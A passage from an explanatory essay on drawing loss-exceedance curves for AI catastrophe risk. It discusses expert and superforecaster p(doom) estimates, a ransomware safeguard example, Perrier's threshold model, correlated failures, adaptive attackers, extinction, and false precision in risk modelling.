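People often sum up their view of AI risk as "p(doom)", a single probability of extinction or something close to it. The tournament's experts put that probability about eight times as high as its superforecasters did. The second point on the curve, the probability of a disaster with more than 800 million deaths, shows that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause an enormous disaster, and much less about whether it would end in extinction. The experts gave such a disaster 5.6 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If one happened, the implied chance of extinction was 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, a factor of only 1.4.

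Two people with the same p(doom) can also disagree widely about disasters short of extinction. Suppose both put the chance of extinction at 1%, but one gives a 2% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity and the other gives 20%. The second person has a much stronger reason to pay for food stocks and emergency hospitals, which would help after a disaster that most people survive.

A curve can also show which disasters a safeguard prevents. The next table starts with SaferAI's figure of 128 ransomware attacks a year and adds an invented attack that spreads automatically, costs $10 billion and happens once in 200 years. Better backups would halve the number of ordinary attacks that succeed, while a way to stop the spread would prevent the large attack.

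| | Attacks costing $0.5 million or more, per year | Attacks costing $1 billion or more, per year | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 128 | 0.005 | $152 million |
| Better backups | 64 | 0.005 | $101 million |
| Stopping the spread | 128 | 0 | $102 million |

The averages are almost identical, but a company worried about next month's attack would choose the backups, and a government worried about a national emergency would choose to stop the spread.

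### Perrier's model of sudden jumps

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a theoretical reason why AI losses might have a heavy tail. He imagines a quantity A, which could be the computing power used in training, the system's autonomy or the strength of attacks on it. Below a critical value A* the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above A* it jumps to a different state and the loss, Y, can be very large. It follows that for any loss y above zero,

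Pr(Y > y) ≤ Pr(A ≥ A*).

If the assumptions are right, making it less likely that A reaches A* puts a lower ceiling on the whole curve.

Perrier also claims that the two probabilities become almost equal for very large losses. He assumes that a loss above y happens exactly when A exceeds A* by some margin, and that this margin shrinks towards zero as y grows. In his main example, however, the system's state moves in proportion to the square root of the distance past A*. If the loss is proportional to the state, the margin grows with y, and a loss ten times larger needs a margin 100 times larger. The losses then have a thinner tail than A, with a tail exponent of 2 if the exponent for A is 1.

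Perrier also considers a state that becomes infinite as A falls towards A* from above. This produces unlimited losses near the threshold, but then a system just past the threshold does more harm than one far beyond it, which is hard to believe. He calls the model a toy model and uses no data. Nobody has identified A or its critical value in a real AI system, so an analyst can't use the model to decide how steep the curve should be.

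### A risk that changes within months

A yearly frequency makes sense for a reactor because the plant stays much the same for decades. AI systems change much faster. A leading model from February 2025 solved about 20% of the Cybench tasks, and by October the best model in SaferAI's study solved 55%. Dividing the superforecasters' 2.13% by the 78 years to 2100 gives about 1 in 3,700 a year, but that figure assumes the risk is the same every year from 2022 to 2099.

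The best reply is to draw a separate curve for each model release. The curve would show what to expect over one year if attackers had unrestricted access to that model and the rest of the world stayed the same. SaferAI's estimates already work roughly like this, since each one depends on the hardest task the AI can solve. When a new model appears, the analyst can test it and look up the matching estimates without questioning the experts again. If the developer's safeguards keep some attackers out, the analyst can multiply the curve's frequencies by the chance that an attacker gets past them.

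This works only until a model can solve every task, after which the analyst needs harder benchmarks and new estimates. The assumption about the rest of the world is also a weak point. Murray and colleagues left out how defenders would respond, reasoning that attackers would probably adopt AI faster. If defenders catch up, even a curve for one model could be out of date within the year.

### Copies that fail together, and attackers who adapt

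Thousands of companies may rely on the same AI model, so one fault can affect them all at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $1 million. Their combined losses average $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing $25 million or more in a year is less than 1 in 20,000. If all the failures have the same cause, the average is still $10 million, but there is a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing $1 billion.

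Insurers know how to model such shared failures. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which treats software subscriptions with AI features as a kind of insurance, explains that the numbers are hard to choose because there is no record of AI catastrophes to fit. It suggests using similar events, such as cloud outages and faulty software updates. These are a reasonable guide to what happens when a model stops working, but a poor guide to what happens when it starts doing harm in every company at once. An analyst could at least draw one curve assuming independent failures and another assuming a shared cause, to show how much the curve depends on that assumption.

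Deliberate attackers are harder to model than faults. Publishing a safety report barely changes how often a pump fails, but a criminal who learns of a new defence can switch to an easier target. Success may also attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues recognise this but estimate the number of attackers separately from their chance of success. If AI doubles the chance of success and the number of attackers then doubles too, losses quadruple.

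The analyst can again draw several curves, one for each way the attackers might react. For ransomware, the analyst would soon learn from new evidence which curve is closest to the truth, since SaferAI's scenario alone involves about 2,000 attempts a year. Learning this for sabotage of a national power grid might take decades, which is a good reason to start with a partial curve that covers only common kinds of misuse.

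### Extinction and the right-hand end

Like the curves for wars and epidemics, the curve for AI has to end at about 8 billion deaths. It ends in a vertical drop whose height is the probability of extinction, so the curve includes p(doom) as its last point.

A harder problem is that the horizontal axis counts only people who are alive at the time. Some people think extinction is far worse than the death of 99% of humanity, because it also rules out all future generations. On a logarithmic axis where each factor of ten spans 10 centimetres, those two outcomes are less than half a millimetre apart. The simplest solution is to mark extinction separately on the graph, with its own probability, and let readers decide how much worse it is.

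### Missing scenarios and false precision

SaferAI's method assigns zero probability to any path to harm that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such paths exist and say they left them out for simplicity. They also chose mostly attacks that have happened before, and they justify this by noting that their forecasts look only 12 months ahead. The omission matters much more for larger disasters over longer periods. If the listed scenarios give a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of 1,000 deaths, and the analyst guesses 1 in 1,000 for all unlisted paths, the guess makes up ten elevenths of the total.

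Kaplan and Garrick would add a row called "other" to the list of scenarios, but AI has no long accident-free record from which to estimate that row, so an analyst would have to guess. The analyst can draw one curve for the named scenarios and a second that includes the guess. A reader can then see how much of the risk comes from scenarios that somebody has studied.

Drawing a smooth line through such guesses may also make them look more reliable than they are. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and their experts differed widely in how well they judged their own uncertainty. There is a little evidence that specialists can spot bad numbers. The researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. But that was one person checking familiar kinds of cyberattack, and nobody has comparable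 experience with losing control of an AI system.

Percentile curves are the usual way to avoid false precision, and they would help here if the band between them were wide enough, which it was not in WASH-1400. SaferAI's range for the average loss from one kind of crime already spans a factor of 200, and the range for the rarest attacks would be wider. Even so, publishing the numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when they only call a risk "high".

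*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems within organisations, is stricter. It allows figures for extreme losses only where the analyst can defend the loss distribution. Otherwise the analyst describes a severe but plausible event, such as the failure of a component that many systems share, and asks whether the organisation could withstand it. The analyst need not estimate the event's probability. Under this rule, an analyst would draw the curve for AI only as far as the evidence on cybercrime supports it and describe larger disasters as scenarios beside it.

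Regulators would still need some protection against those disasters. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They suggest that AI developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. But they say developers can't yet give firm guarantees for AI, because nobody understands the inner workings of current systems well enough. A reactor designer can show that a containment building will withstand a given pressure, but an AI developer has no equivalent test for the most severe events, at the right-hand end of the curve.
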